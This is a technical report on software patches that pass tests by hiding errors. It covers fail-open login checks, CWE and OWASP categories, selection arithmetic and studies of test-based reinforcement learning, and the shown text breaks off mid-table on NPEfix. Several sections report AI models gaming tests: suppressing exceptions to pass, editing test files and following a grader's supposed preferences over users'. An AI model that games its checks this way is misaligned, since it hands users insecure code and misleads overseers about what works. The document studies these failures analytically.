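# Code fixes that pass tests by suppressing errors, and when they fail open

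## What it means for a fix to hide an error

A program suppresses an error when it carries on after a failure and gives the code that depends on the failed step no sign that anything went wrong. Programmers do this by accident and on purpose, sometimes for good reasons. It causes trouble in software repair because a patch can make a failing test pass by suppressing the error instead of removing its cause, whether a person, a repair tool or a language model wrote the patch. The difference matters most in code that guards something. A program that cannot complete a security check *fails open* if it grants access or lets data through anyway, and *fails closed* if it refuses access or stops.

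### Exceptions, null values, crashes and tests

A program consists largely of functions, named pieces of code that take input, do a job and return a result to the code that called them. A function that cannot do its job usually either returns a special value such as null (`None` in Python), which stands for the absence of a value, or raises an exception. An exception halts the function at once and travels back through the chain of callers until it reaches a handler, a block of code for dealing with it. An exception that reaches no handler ends the program, a common kind of crash. Web servers usually have a last handler at the top of the chain, so the visitor sees an error page with the status code 500, "internal server error", while the server keeps running.

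Null is the easier signal to miss, because often nothing forces the caller to check for it. A simple example appears in *CWE-703*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring software mistakes that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. A few lines of C read text with a standard function that returns null when reading fails. The code never checks the returned value, and copies whatever is in the memory set aside for the text into a second block of memory, which can overflow. The damage therefore happens on a later line than the failed read. The line where a program visibly fails, which programmers call the *crash site*, is often far from the defect.

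A test is a program that runs some code on chosen input and checks the outcome. A patch is a change to the code. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether to accept the patch, such as a test suite or a replay of the crashing input. A patch is *plausible* if it passes every check in the oracle, whether or not it is correct. A *root-cause fix* removes the defect that produced the error, while a *symptom fix* stops the observed failure but leaves the defect in place.

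### Four forms of suppression

The simplest way to silence an error is to catch everything.

```python
try:
    total = add_up(order)
except Exception:
    total = 0
```

Python runs the line under `try`, and if that line raises an exception, it jumps to the line under `except`. `Exception` covers nearly every kind of error, so this is a *broad catch*, a handler that also catches errors its author did not foresee. The author may have had an empty order in mind, but a lost database connection or a misspelt variable name inside `add_up` now also produces a bill of zero. A wrong result like this, with no error, warning or crash, is called a *silent failure*.

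A broad catch, which uses one handler for every exception, becomes more harmful as code changes, according to MITRE's *CWE-396*. Its Java example shows two versions of the same code. The first has separate handlers for three named exception types, all of which write the same message to a log. The second has a single handler for every exception. Both treat the three named types identically, but MITRE labels the first good and the second bad because they differ when the code is changed later. If a programmer's change allows a new type of exception, the compiler will report that the first version doesn't handle it, but will give no such warning for the second. The broad catch also catches errors that indicate a bug, and it can hide an attacker's traces by making unexpected failures hard to investigate.

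Another form puts a default value where a null used to cause a crash.

```python
account = find_account(user)
limit = account.limit if account is not None else 1000
```

Before the patch, the program crashed when `find_account` returned `None`. The patched program instead gives the user a credit limit of 1000. That default can be reasonable if the user has no account, but it is a bad result if the database did not respond, and the patched line treats both cases the same way. Hiding an error can have worse consequences than a wrong credit limit. MITRE cites a cryptocurrency library that fell back on insecure random numbers instead of reporting a failure, and so generated wallet keys that were not unique.

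A program can also carry out a validation correctly and then take no notice of the result.

```python
if not signature_is_valid(update):
    log("bad signature")
install(update)
```

The function installs the update even when the signature is bad, because no line stops it after the check fails. The log entry makes this look like error handling. An engineer who reads the log may notice the failure, but the code that requested the update gets no indication of it.

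The last form is a guard, a condition that skips the crashing line.

```python
if n < len(rules) and rules[n].forbids(request):
    return "refused"
return "allowed"
```

The original code lacked the check `n < len(rules)` and crashed whenever `n` pointed past the end of the list of rules. Python now evaluates the second half of the condition only if this check passes, so the code no longer crashes. But whatever made `n` too large is still there, and a request that a rule should have stopped now goes through.

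MITRE's *CWE-390* covers code that detects an error and then does nothing about it. One of its examples is a Java function that reads a file and whose exception handler is empty except for the comment "do nothing, but catch so it'll compile". The oracle here is Java's compiler, which rejects code that doesn't account for certain exceptions. Discarding the error in an empty handler is the easiest way to satisfy the compiler, but when reading fails, the function returns null instead of the file's text.

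MITRE's corrected version reports each error and raises it again for the caller to handle. Its final handler is a broad catch, which CWE-396 lists as a weakness, but it does not suppress the error because the caller still receives an exception. Counting the broad catches in a body of code therefore does not measure how many errors the code suppresses.

### A login during an outage

Suppose a company's employees log in with digital certificates, files used to verify the holder's identity. When an employee loses a laptop, the company revokes the certificate on it, and the login function must then refuse that certificate. The function checks whether a certificate has been revoked by querying a revocation service over the network.

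```python
def login(cert):
    if is_revoked(cert):
        return 403      # refused
    return 200          # logged in

def is_revoked(cert):
    return query_service(cert)   # raises Timeout if no reply comes
```

One day the service stops replying. The `Timeout` exception finds no handler in this code, and the web server returns status 500. An engineer reproduces the problem in a test, which asserts only that the server error does not occur:

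```python
def test_login_during_outage():
    stop_service()
    status = send_login_request(valid_cert)
    assert status != 500
```

The test fails, as it should. One patch that makes it pass treats a missing reply as good news:

```python
def is_revoked(cert):
    try:
        return query_service(cert)
    except Timeout:
        return False    # "not revoked"
```

Changing `False` to `True` gives another patch, in which every timeout counts as a revocation. A longer patch tries three times and then reports a specific error:

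```python
def is_revoked(cert):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return query_service(cert)
        except Timeout:
            continue
    raise StatusUnknown()

def login(cert):
    try:
        revoked = is_revoked(cert)
    except StatusUnknown:
        return 503      # service unavailable, try again later
    return 403 if revoked else 200
```

The table gives the outcome for each state of the certificate and of the service.

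| Certificate | Revocation service | Original code | Handler returns "not revoked" | Handler returns "revoked" | Retries, then reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Replies | Logged in | Logged in | Logged in | Logged in |
| Revoked | Replies | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Valid | Times out once, then replies | Error 500 | Logged in | Refused | Logged in |
| Revoked | Times out once, then replies | Error 500 | Logged in | Refused | Refused |
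| Valid | Down | Error 500 | Logged in | Refused | Error 503 |
| Revoked | Down | Error 500 | Logged in | Refused | Error 503 |
| *Result of the test* | | *Fails* | *Passes* | *Passes* | *Passes* |

All three patches are plausible because the test covers only the row with a valid certificate and a service that is down. Only the patch that returns "not revoked" lets in the holder of a revoked certificate, and only when the service fails to reply. The test never tries a revoked certificate during an outage. The original code was broken, but it failed closed because it raised a visible error and let nobody in. The patch that returns "not revoked" hides that error and lets people in without checking whether their certificates have been revoked.

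A test that looks stricter can make matters worse. If the engineer had required status 200, only the fail-open patch would have passed. If the engineer had ruled out every status from 500 upwards, which web servers reserve for server errors, the patch that retries and reports would have failed because it returns 503, and the other two would have passed. A test with a revoked certificate and a stopped service would expose the fail-open patch but still not distinguish the other two.

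The handler that returns "revoked" keeps intruders out, but it also refuses an employee with a valid certificate. The employee may apply for a new certificate, and support staff end up looking for a revocation that never happened. Returning status 503 instead directs everyone to the actual fault.

Someone with a stolen, revoked certificate could also try to cause the outage deliberately by blocking traffic between the login server and the revocation service, and the fail-open patch would then let them in. MITRE's *CWE-636*, the catalogue's entry on failing open, has a similar example from network hardware. A switch normally sends each message only to the machine it is for. When its address table overflows, it may send every message to every machine instead, so an attacker can flood the table with false addresses and listen in.

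### Suppression, symptom fixes and failing open

Suppressing an error, fixing only a symptom and failing open are separate properties, though discussions of bad patches often conflate them. A patch suppresses an error if it keeps the calling code from receiving any sign of it, is a symptom fix if it leaves the defect in place, and fails open if it grants access when a check can't be completed. The handler that returns "revoked" suppresses the timeout but fails closed. A login function would fail open without suppressing the error if it let the employee in, attached a warning that the certificate hadn't been checked and alerted the staff on duty. Much suppression doesn't affect access; the bill of zero, for example, fails neither open nor closed.

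Whether a login patch is a symptom fix depends on why the service timed out, which the patch's code does not show. If the login server was sending its queries to a machine that the company had retired, all three patches are symptom fixes, including the careful one, and the root-cause fix is to correct the address. If the service was healthy but occasionally slow, as networked services are, the defect is that the login function does not handle a missing reply, and the patch that retries and reports fixes it.

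The guard on the list of rules shows how a symptom fix can be safe. Instead of skipping the crashing line, a programmer can put a different condition in front of it:

```python
if n >= len(rules):
    return "error: rule missing"
```

The value of `n` is still wrong, so this patch fixes only a symptom. But the request stops and the caller receives an error code, so the patch fails closed and suppresses nothing. It is a reasonable stopgap while someone looks for the miscalculation. The version that skipped the rule left the same defect in place and also failed open.

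### Fail-safe defaults

The preference for failing closed goes back to the era of time-sharing computers, when many users first shared one machine. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should deny access by default and grant it only under specified conditions. They write that a mechanism that instead grants access unless it finds a reason to refuse has "the wrong psychological base for secure system design".

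The principle as stated concerns how to frame the access decision and does not mention timeouts or exceptions. But it extends easily to errors. A check that did not finish has not established any condition for granting access, so the default of denying access still applies.

The login example breaks the principle even before an error occurs, because `is_revoked` checks for a reason to exclude the user. When no reply comes, it has found no such reason, and a handler that returns `False` on a timeout fails open. In a function named `is_confirmed_valid`, the same handler would have failed closed. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines of a patch may therefore be unable to tell whether `return False` is safe.

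Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why such mistakes last. In arguing for simple designs, they observe that errors that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, which seldom includes attempts at improper access. An employee who is wrongly locked out will call the help desk, but an intruder who is wrongly let in has no reason to report the error.

Failing closed can also create a security problem by denying access to legitimate users. Saltzer and Schroeder list unauthorized denial of use as a kind of security violation, alongside unauthorized release and modification of information, and give deliberately crashing a system as one example. Under either of the patches that fail closed, an attacker who can stop the revocation service from responding can lock out the whole company. Designers can sometimes ease the tradeoff between failing open and failing closed by applying different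 rules to different people. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and people inside may use only in an emergency.

### The CWE entries and OWASP's category A10

Security staff label vulnerabilities with numbers from MITRE's CWE catalogue, so its distinctions affect what anyone can later count. The entries relevant to error suppression form a small tree. CWE-703, at the top, covers any failure to anticipate or properly handle exceptional conditions. CWE-755, below it, covers conditions that a program handles wrongly or not at all. CWE-390 (detecting an error without acting on it), CWE-396 (catching exceptions too broadly) and CWE-636 (failing open) are below CWE-755. MITRE discourages labelling real vulnerabilities with the top two entries because they are too general.

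CWE-636 only partly matches this report's definition of failing open. MITRE defines it as a product design that, after an error, falls back to a less secure state than other available options, such as the weakest encryption method. This is broader than granting access after an incomplete check, but also narrower because it covers design flaws, while a careless error handler is an implementation mistake. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", meaning to keep the product working and so save on administration and support. According to a 2008 note, there were few published examples because design flaws are hard to fix and people rarely report them. A low count of CWE-636 reports is therefore weak evidence that failing open is rare.

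Vulnerability records labelled CWE-391, "Unchecked Error Condition", may describe any of three problems. MITRE's *CWE-391* explains that the entry merged three source taxonomies that defined it differently. One used it for an empty handler, where the program detects the error and discards it. Another used it for a returned value that the program never checks, and the third for an exception that nothing catches. The last is close to the opposite of suppression, since an uncaught exception is hard to miss. MITRE withdrew the entry on October 28, 2026, with version 5.0 of the catalogue, and now directs analysts to separate entries, including CWE-1069 for empty handlers, CWE-252 for unchecked values and CWE-248 for uncaught exceptions.

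The Top 10 from the security organization OWASP, the best-known list of web application risks, contains a similar mixture. The 2025 edition has two new categories, including A10, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", according to SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10*, which covered the near-final draft released in November 2025. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarizes A10 as poor error handling that leaves systems in insecure states. It lists failing open as one example and failing closed as one remedy.

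The category gives failing open a prominent place, but it is of little use for measuring it. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 member weaknesses, taken from OWASP's own mapping. They include CWE-390, CWE-396 and CWE-636, but also uncaught exceptions, division by zero, and error messages that reveal sensitive information. A10 therefore covers both a program that crashes on bad input and the same program after a patch has hidden the crash. Tools that use the label have the same problem. ZAP's *Alert Tag* page shows five alerts that this web security scanner files under A10, none of which is for a check that fails open. They include alerts for buffer overflows, integer overflows and inputs that expand until they exhaust the server.

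## Why passing tests can reward error suppression

A patch that fails open passed the login test because the test covered only one situation and ruled out only one outcome. Every practical test suite leaves some situations untested, and many tests rule out little more than a crash. A patch that hides an error therefore has a better chance of passing than most other wrong patches. A language model could learn to write such patches if its training rewards it for passing tests. The logic of this argument is easy to check, but there is much less evidence that it explains how current models behave.

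### Plausible patches and correct patches

Let X be the set of all situations the program can meet, where each situation includes the state of the services the program depends on. Let p(x) be the patched program's outcome in situation x, whether it returns a value or raises an exception. For each x, a specification gives the set S(x) of acceptable outcomes. A test suite has n tests, and test i sets up one situation xᵢ and accepts a set of outcomes Aᵢ.

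```
p is correct     if p(x)  is in S(x) for every x in X
p is plausible   if p(xᵢ) is in Aᵢ   for every i from 1 to n
```

A wrong patch can be plausible because it fails only in situations outside the suite, or because some Aᵢ accepts outcomes that S(xᵢ) does not. The login test had both problems. The handler that returns "not revoked" goes wrong only outside the suite. The handler that returns "revoked" goes wrong in the tested situation itself, but still passes because Aᵢ wrongly included status 403.

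Tests can also be too strict. If Aᵢ leaves out an outcome that S(xᵢ) allows, a correct patch can fail. For example, the patch that returns 503 would have failed if the test had ruled out every server error. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies, that a test may depend on a particular message that a different but valid fix would not produce. They also note that a test can run a changed line without checking what the line did, so a suite that runs all of the code may still check little of it.

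### Why crashes fail tests and default values often pass

The widely used Python test runner pytest calls each test function and passes the test if the function returns normally. If an exception escapes, the test fails, and a failed `assert` statement raises one. A test without an assertion therefore passes whatever the code does, as long as no exception escapes.

```python
def test_checkout():
    checkout(order)
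```

If `checkout` raises an exception, this test fails. If a programmer wraps the body of `checkout` in a broad catch that returns zero, the test passes, even though the shop may now be charging customers nothing. Loose assertions are nearly as permissive. A default of zero satisfies `assert total >= 0`, and an empty list satisfies a check that the result is a list. When the oracle only replays a crashing input, any patch that keeps the program running will pass.

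Suppressing an error turns an abnormal exit into a normal one, which is enough to pass a test that only checks for crashes. It also takes little understanding of the program. Whoever writes the patch needs to know where the exception appeared, which is in the error report, and what type of value the caller expects. A root-cause fix requires finding the defect, which may be several functions away from the exception.

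One exception handler can also make many failing tests pass at once. Suppose 30 tests fail because each begins by loading a configuration file and the loading function raises an exception. If a handler catches the exception and returns an empty configuration, every test that doesn't depend on the file's contents will pass.

### A selection example

Suppose a tool writes 100 candidate patches for one bug and keeps those that pass the test suite. The numbers are invented. Twenty candidates are correct and pass 95% of the time; an overly strict test rejects them the other 5%. Twenty suppress the error and pass 80% of the time. The other 60 are wrong in some other way and pass 5% of the time.

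| Kind of patch | Candidates | Survivors | Share of survivors | Survivors after an added test | Share after the added test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 19 | 50% | 19 | 73% |
| Suppresses the error | 20 | 16 | 42% | 4 | 15% |
| Wrong in another way | 60 | 3 | 8% | 3 | 12% |
| *Total* | *100* | *38* | *100%* | *26* | *100%* |

The test suite cuts ordinary mistakes from 60 to 3, but patches that suppress errors rise from 20% of the candidates to 42% of those that pass. Among wrong patches alone, their share rises from 25% to 84%.

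Each kind's share of the passing patches is its number of candidates times its chance of passing, divided by the sum of those products over all kinds. Writing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 doesn't change these shares, because it multiplies every product by ten. Stopping at the first patch that passes doesn't help either. If the tool produces candidates in random order, that patch also has a 42% chance of suppressing the error.

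Suppose we add a test that makes a security check fail and requires the program to refuse access. If it rejects 12 of the 16 suppressing patches and nothing else, suppressing patches fall to 15% of those that still pass, and correct patches rise to 73%. The remaining four might refuse access but hide the reason, like the handler that returns "revoked", or they might fail open in a part of the program that the new test doesn't cover. A hundred more tests of ordinary logins might have rejected none of the 12, because a patch that fails open can behave correctly whenever the check completes.

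Real pools of candidate patches can be much worse than this one. Wu and colleagues cite Long and Rinard's analysis of two repair tools that predate language models. In that analysis, plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Some patches from tools of that period passed the tests by deleting functionality.

### Tests as the reward in training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For code, the grader is often a test suite. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal teaching example that runs the model's code against the tests with pytest for up to three seconds, then returns a reward of 1.0 if pytest reports success and 0.0 otherwise. Developers also use tests as graders on a large scale. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next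 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen series, calls unit tests "a reliable and scalable learning signal" and explains how the developers generated them automatically.

Suppose that a model facing a crash suppresses the error with probability θ and otherwise attempts a real repair. Suppression passes the tests with probability s, and an attempted repair passes with probability r.

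```
expected reward               = θ·s + (1 − θ)·r
rate of change as θ increases = s − r
```

Training pushes the model towards suppression whenever s is greater than r. Here r covers all attempted repairs, including failed ones, because a model can't guarantee that its repair will be correct. In the selection example, correct patches pass more often than suppressing ones, but if the 80 candidates that did not suppress the error were all attempts at a real repair, only 22 of them passed. That makes r 27.5%, while s is 80%, so suppressing patches pass almost three times as often as attempted repairs. The added test cuts s to 20%, so training then favours attempting a repair.

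The incentive to suppress errors also depends on how hard the bug is. Let c be the chance that an attempted repair is correct. With the pass rates from the example, an attempted repair passes with probability r = 0.95c + 0.05(1 − c). Under the original suite, suppression is more likely to pass than an attempted repair unless more than five in six attempts are correct. With the added test, that threshold falls to one in six. The incentive should therefore be strongest on bugs the model can seldom fix, and should weaken as the model improves.

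When reward depends only on passing tests, a model that admits it could not find the cause of an error earns nothing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when only success earns reward, a safe fallback is always worse than a long-shot attempt.

A grader's average error rate can hide a systematic error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, uses two rates: the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward and the chance that a correct answer earns none. The learning signal is multiplied by one minus their sum. In the selection example, the rates are 24% and 5%, so 71% of the signal remains, but 16 of the 19 wrongly rewarded patches are of a single kind. The review calls a systematic grader error exploitable if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.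 A broad catch is a good candidate because a model can put one in almost any program.

### When tests do not reward suppression

The argument assumes that the tests are loose. If a test requires an order to total exactly 42, a handler that returns zero fails it. A default value passes only if it happens to be the right answer, such as an empty list for a search with no matches. But checking exact values catches suppression only on inputs that trigger the error. If the tests never trigger a handler, it doesn't affect their results, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages it.

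Tests that expect an exception reverse the incentive.

```python
def test_outage_is_reported():
    stop_service()
    with pytest.raises(StatusUnknown):
        is_revoked(cert)
```

This test passes only if `StatusUnknown` propagates out of `is_revoked`, so a patch that swallows the exception fails. *A Tool for Generating Exceptional Behavior Tests With Large Language Models* (2025) presents software that generates such tests, so programmers don't have to write all of them by hand.

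A grader can read the code as well as run it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming tasks, found that a language model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, while extra hidden tests added little. Its examples of cheating include hardcoding the expected answers and editing the test files. A handler that returns a default is harder to judge because it is sometimes the right design. Replacing tests altogether creates other shortcuts. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, rewards that come only from code-analysis tools push models towards short or empty programs, which give the tools nothing to flag.

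### Conjectures about current models

On October 9, 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained on X that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". Karpathy (2025) connected this to reinforcement learning and called for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions", though he said he didn't know what the labs do in training. A second post showed a function that divided one number by another with an absurd number of checks. The complaint drew thousands of likes, which suggests that many programmers recognized the behaviour, but his explanation of the cause is still a guess.

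Other programmers give a more detailed version of the same diagnosis. They argue that reinforcement learning trains models to avoid failures that are easy to detect, such as crashes and failed unit tests, so the models write code that logs a warning and returns zero when a database query fails. Some of these programmers now give their models standing instructions to fail early and visibly. Their diagnosis fits the arithmetic above, but they based it on code they happened to see and did not compare models trained in different ways.

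In Cognition's announcement of its coding model, *Introducing SWE-1.5*, Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) similarly write that rewards based only on unit tests lead to verbose code with "excessive try-catch blocks", the equivalent in many languages of Python's `try` and `except`. They describe a weaker mechanism than the one in the inequality. Such rewards, they say, give models no incentive to write good code, which would let a bad habit survive without rewarding it. To address this, they added written criteria for code quality and an automated agent that tries out the finished product. Cognition advertises "fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks" as a result, but neither the announcement nor the advertisement gives a count.

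### Experiments that vary the reward

A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards and count the errors that each copy's code suppresses. The closest experiments from 2026 varied the reward but measured outcomes other than error suppression.

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models to fix small planted bugs. When they rewarded only passing tests, the smallest model's average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines. They also asked the models to debug programs that had no bugs. The smallest model left 31% of these programs untouched before training, but only 19% after training with the tests-only reward. When they added a reward for changing only the necessary lines, the figure rose to 48%, with about the same pass rate on programs that did have bugs. So the reward for passing tests encouraged changes the model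 didn't need to make to pass.

Some of those changes may have been exception handlers, but Zhan and colleagues did not count how many were. On new bugs, the smallest model also edited slightly fewer lines after training on tests alone than before it (13.8 versus 15.3), although a smaller share of the edited lines were necessary. The extra reward would not reliably prevent suppression either, because the same tests determine whether an edit counts as repairing the bug, so a short handler in the right place could still score well.

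Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, investigated whether training with weak tests makes a model worse. The question matters in practice because an audit Zhang cites found that, in two public collections of training tasks, 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. In the main experiment, Zhang trained copies of a small Qwen model on the same 250 short Python tasks. Some copies received rewards based on the original tests, about three per task, and others received rewards based on about a hundred generated tests per task.

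The weak tests rewarded wrong code. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the larger suite, classed about 48% as wrong, and did not confirm the rest as real bugs. But such answers did not become more common over 400 steps of training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. On new tasks, the two groups finished within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Zhang interprets this to mean that training selected errors the model already made, rather than teaching it to exploit the tests.

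This counts against the simplest version of the reinforcement learning explanation, in which any kind of wrong answer that passes becomes more common. It is weaker evidence about error suppression. All 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors that Zhang examined were different, whereas a model could use the same broad catch to pass tests in thousands of tasks. Programs written for short puzzles also rarely encounter failed network requests or missing files. Zhang limits the conclusions to small models and short training.

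### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research measured exception handling. They changed what models believed about the reward without changing the reward itself.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader prefers code with handlers that catch specific exceptions and return a fallback value, while users prefer code that stops as soon as something goes wrong. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies then write programs. If the first copy writes more handlers than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents give the grader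 and users opposite preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference might treat it as evidence of what users want. The researchers ran the same comparison for two other style choices, about loops and quotation marks, and also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against EU law.

They applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from one run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tasks and all three styles, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the earliest and latest snapshots. Its behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The published o3 result combines the three styles, so it doesn't show how much the tendency grew for exception handling.

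Separate results for exception handling come from two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained versions of both by rewarding them for passing unit tests, and these versions learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, both cheating versions followed the grader's supposed preference about exceptions more closely than the original models did. On a longer task, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote an exception handler, regardless of what its documents contained.

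A model's use of exception handlers can therefore depend on what it believes a grader wants, and rewards for passing tests can strengthen that dependence. But the experiment does not show what models believe about graders when researchers haven't planted a belief. By the same logic, a model that expected graders to prefer visible failures would write fewer handlers. Højmark and colleagues also treated exception handling as a neutral style choice and did not assess whether the handlers hid errors the caller needed to know about.

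One of their control measurements is more directly relevant to Karpathy's guess. Before the researchers planted any beliefs, the share of short Python programs with exception handling was near the same extreme at all four o3 snapshots. Training between the first and last snapshots therefore seems to have changed this habit little on such tasks, although earlier training could have changed it.

### Imitation and the preferences of human raters

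Models may also suppress errors because people do. The existing code they first learn from includes empty handlers and convenient defaults. Tests would then do little to remove the habit, since an unneeded handler rarely changes a test's result. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) found a similar pattern in unnecessary precautions, though these were actions, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code, rather than exception handlers. Runs with these precautions succeeded as often as other runs, so a reward based on success did not discourage them. Zhang's finding that the rewarded mistakes existed before training also fits this explanation.

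Another explanation is that models learned to suppress errors from human raters, whose judgments developers also use in training. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) proposes that raters penalize a crash more heavily than a wrong result. The inequality is the same as before, with a rater's approval in place of a passed test. Parris found 1.8 times as many serious warnings about hidden failures per file in code attributed to AI as in human code. That is weak evidence against imitation alone, because a model that only copied human habits should suppress errors about as often as people do. But a model might copy tutorials more than finished products, or respond to users who ask for robust code. Either raters or tests could produce the excess, so the comparison cannot separate their influence.

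Adding error handlers is not always the easiest way to make code run. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) compared 450 scripts that three models wrote for construction safety tasks. GPT-4o-Mini's scripts ran successfully most often, at 94.7%, and were the least likely to include error handling. This rules out a simple rule that more handlers mean more working scripts, but the three models differ in too many other ways for it to refute either explanation based on rewards.

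Counting how often a model's fixes suppress errors at each stage of its training would help separate these explanations. If imitation is the main cause, suppression should be present before any reinforcement learning. If raters are the cause, it should increase during training on their judgments. If tests are the cause, it should increase during training on tests, especially for bugs the model seldom fixes, and decrease when developers add tests that expect exceptions. The causes could also work together, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, and human code contains plenty of suppressed errors to imitate.

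## Experiments with automatic recovery and repair before language models

Researchers built software that hides errors automatically long before language models wrote code. One line of work, which began in 2004, suppressed errors deliberately so that a server under attack would keep serving its users instead of crashing. Another aimed to build tools that repair bugs, but a 2015 reanalysis found that the tools had mostly passed their tests by deleting the code that failed. The two lines of work often produced similar edits, but researchers judged them by opposite standards. Neither measured how often a program granted access it should have refused, though some experiments addressed closely related questions.

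### Failure-oblivious computing

C does not prevent a program from writing past the end of the block of memory set aside for some data. The write may damage other data and crash the program. An attacker may also be able to choose input that plants new instructions for the program to run. Some compilers, which translate source code into runnable programs, guard against this by adding checks to memory accesses and stopping the program when a check fails.

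In 2004, *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, by Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, described a compiler that adds memory checks to programs but lets them continue when a check fails. The compiled programs discard invalid writes and use made-up values for invalid reads. Some values can make a program hang. For example, the file manager Midnight Commander has a loop that sometimes reads past the end of a block of memory in search of a slash, and the loop never ends if the made-up values never include one. The compiler therefore supplies all the small integers in turn, with extra zeros and ones because programs read those most often.

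The researchers took five widely used programs with known memory errors and compiled each three ways: normally, with checks that stop the program, and with the failure-oblivious compiler. Then they gave each version the input that triggers the error.

| Program | Trigger | Normal version | Version that stops | Failure-oblivious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine (email) | Sender's name with many special characters | Crashes while loading the mailbox | Stops while loading the mailbox | Shortens the name in the message list, and shows it in full when the user opens the message |
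| Apache (web server) | Web address that overfills a table | One worker process crashes, and Apache replaces it | One worker process stops, and Apache replaces it | Answers correctly |
| Sendmail (mail server) | Crafted email address | Corrupts memory, and may run an attacker's code | Stops at startup, before any attack | Rejects the address as too long |
| Midnight Commander | Archive with many links | Crashes | Stops | Shows the link as broken |
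| Mutt (email) | Unusual folder name | Crashes | Stops before the user can do anything | Reports that the folder does not exist |

Apache lost nothing by continuing, because it never used the data it discarded. In Sendmail and Mutt, continuing turned a memory error into an ordinary error that the program could already handle. Mutt truncated the folder name, the mail server replied that no such folder existed, and the user could go on to other folders. The operation still failed, and somebody received an error message.

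Sendmail's safe outcome depended on a length check that happened to come next, and the technique can't guarantee that one exists. If a program reads past the end of a permissions table in which 1 means "allowed", the invented value may well be 1, and the program would then fail open. None of the five errors was in access-control code, so the experiment could not show how often this would happen.

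Rinard and colleagues also ran their project's website on the failure-oblivious Apache for nine months, attacking it from time to time, and saw no odd behaviour and received no complaints. Their Sendmail correctly handled hundreds of thousands of messages over several days while they repeatedly sent it the attack message. These results are good evidence that the servers stayed up, but weaker evidence that nothing went wrong unnoticed, because a silent failure rarely produces a complaint.

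"Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing" gives two main reasons for thinking it acceptable to continue after a memory error. Discarding invalid writes confines the damage to the data for the current request. Servers also handle requests more or less separately, so a wrong result in one seldom affects the next, which the paper calls a short error propagation distance. Restarting, the usual alternative, does not help if the bad input is still there afterwards, like the message that crashes Pine every time it loads the mailbox. The paper expects the technique to work badly for numerical programs, since a single wrong number can spread through a whole calculation. It also advises against using the technique during development, when stopping does little harm and someone is available to find the bug.

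The compiler can keep a log of memory errors, but Rinard and colleagues wrote that "hiding errors is one of the primary goals of this research". They named two drawbacks. A program that continues after an error may follow a path that its programmer never foresaw, with unacceptable results, and programmers who know that something will compensate for their errors may take less trouble to avoid them. As a benefit, the researchers hoped that administrators could safely ignore patches for memory errors, which would leave the defects in place indefinitely.

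A later system, ClearView, watched a program run normally and learned rules that the program's data always obeyed. When an attack broke one of these rules, ClearView enforced it. A hostile team attacked ten vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and ClearView's patches blocked nine of them. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) judged at least four of the nine patches correct, although ClearView's designers had not aimed for correctness. The patched browser also displayed all 57 harmless pages that the attackers had picked to check for side effects. Recovery can therefore stop attacks when its designers target a specific kind of memory error and test it against attackers.

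### NPEfix and null errors in Java

Java checks memory accesses itself and raises an exception when one is invalid. Its best-known crash is the null pointer exception, which occurs when a program tries to use an object and finds null instead. *NPEfix* (Cornu, Durieux and colleagues, 2015) applied the failure-oblivious idea to these crashes. When a program is about to use a null and no handler would catch the exception, the tool tries nine strategies, which either replace the null or skip some code. The researchers tested each strategy on 11 real bugs from Apache's open-source Java libraries.

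| What NPEfix does about the null | Bugs silenced, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Uses another existing object, on this line only | 3 |
| Uses another existing object from here on | 2 |
| Creates a new object, for this line only | 7 |
| Creates a new object and uses it from here on | 5 |
| Skips the line | 5 |
| Leaves the function and returns null | 4 |
| Leaves the function and returns a new object | 8 |
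| Leaves the function and returns an existing object | 7 |
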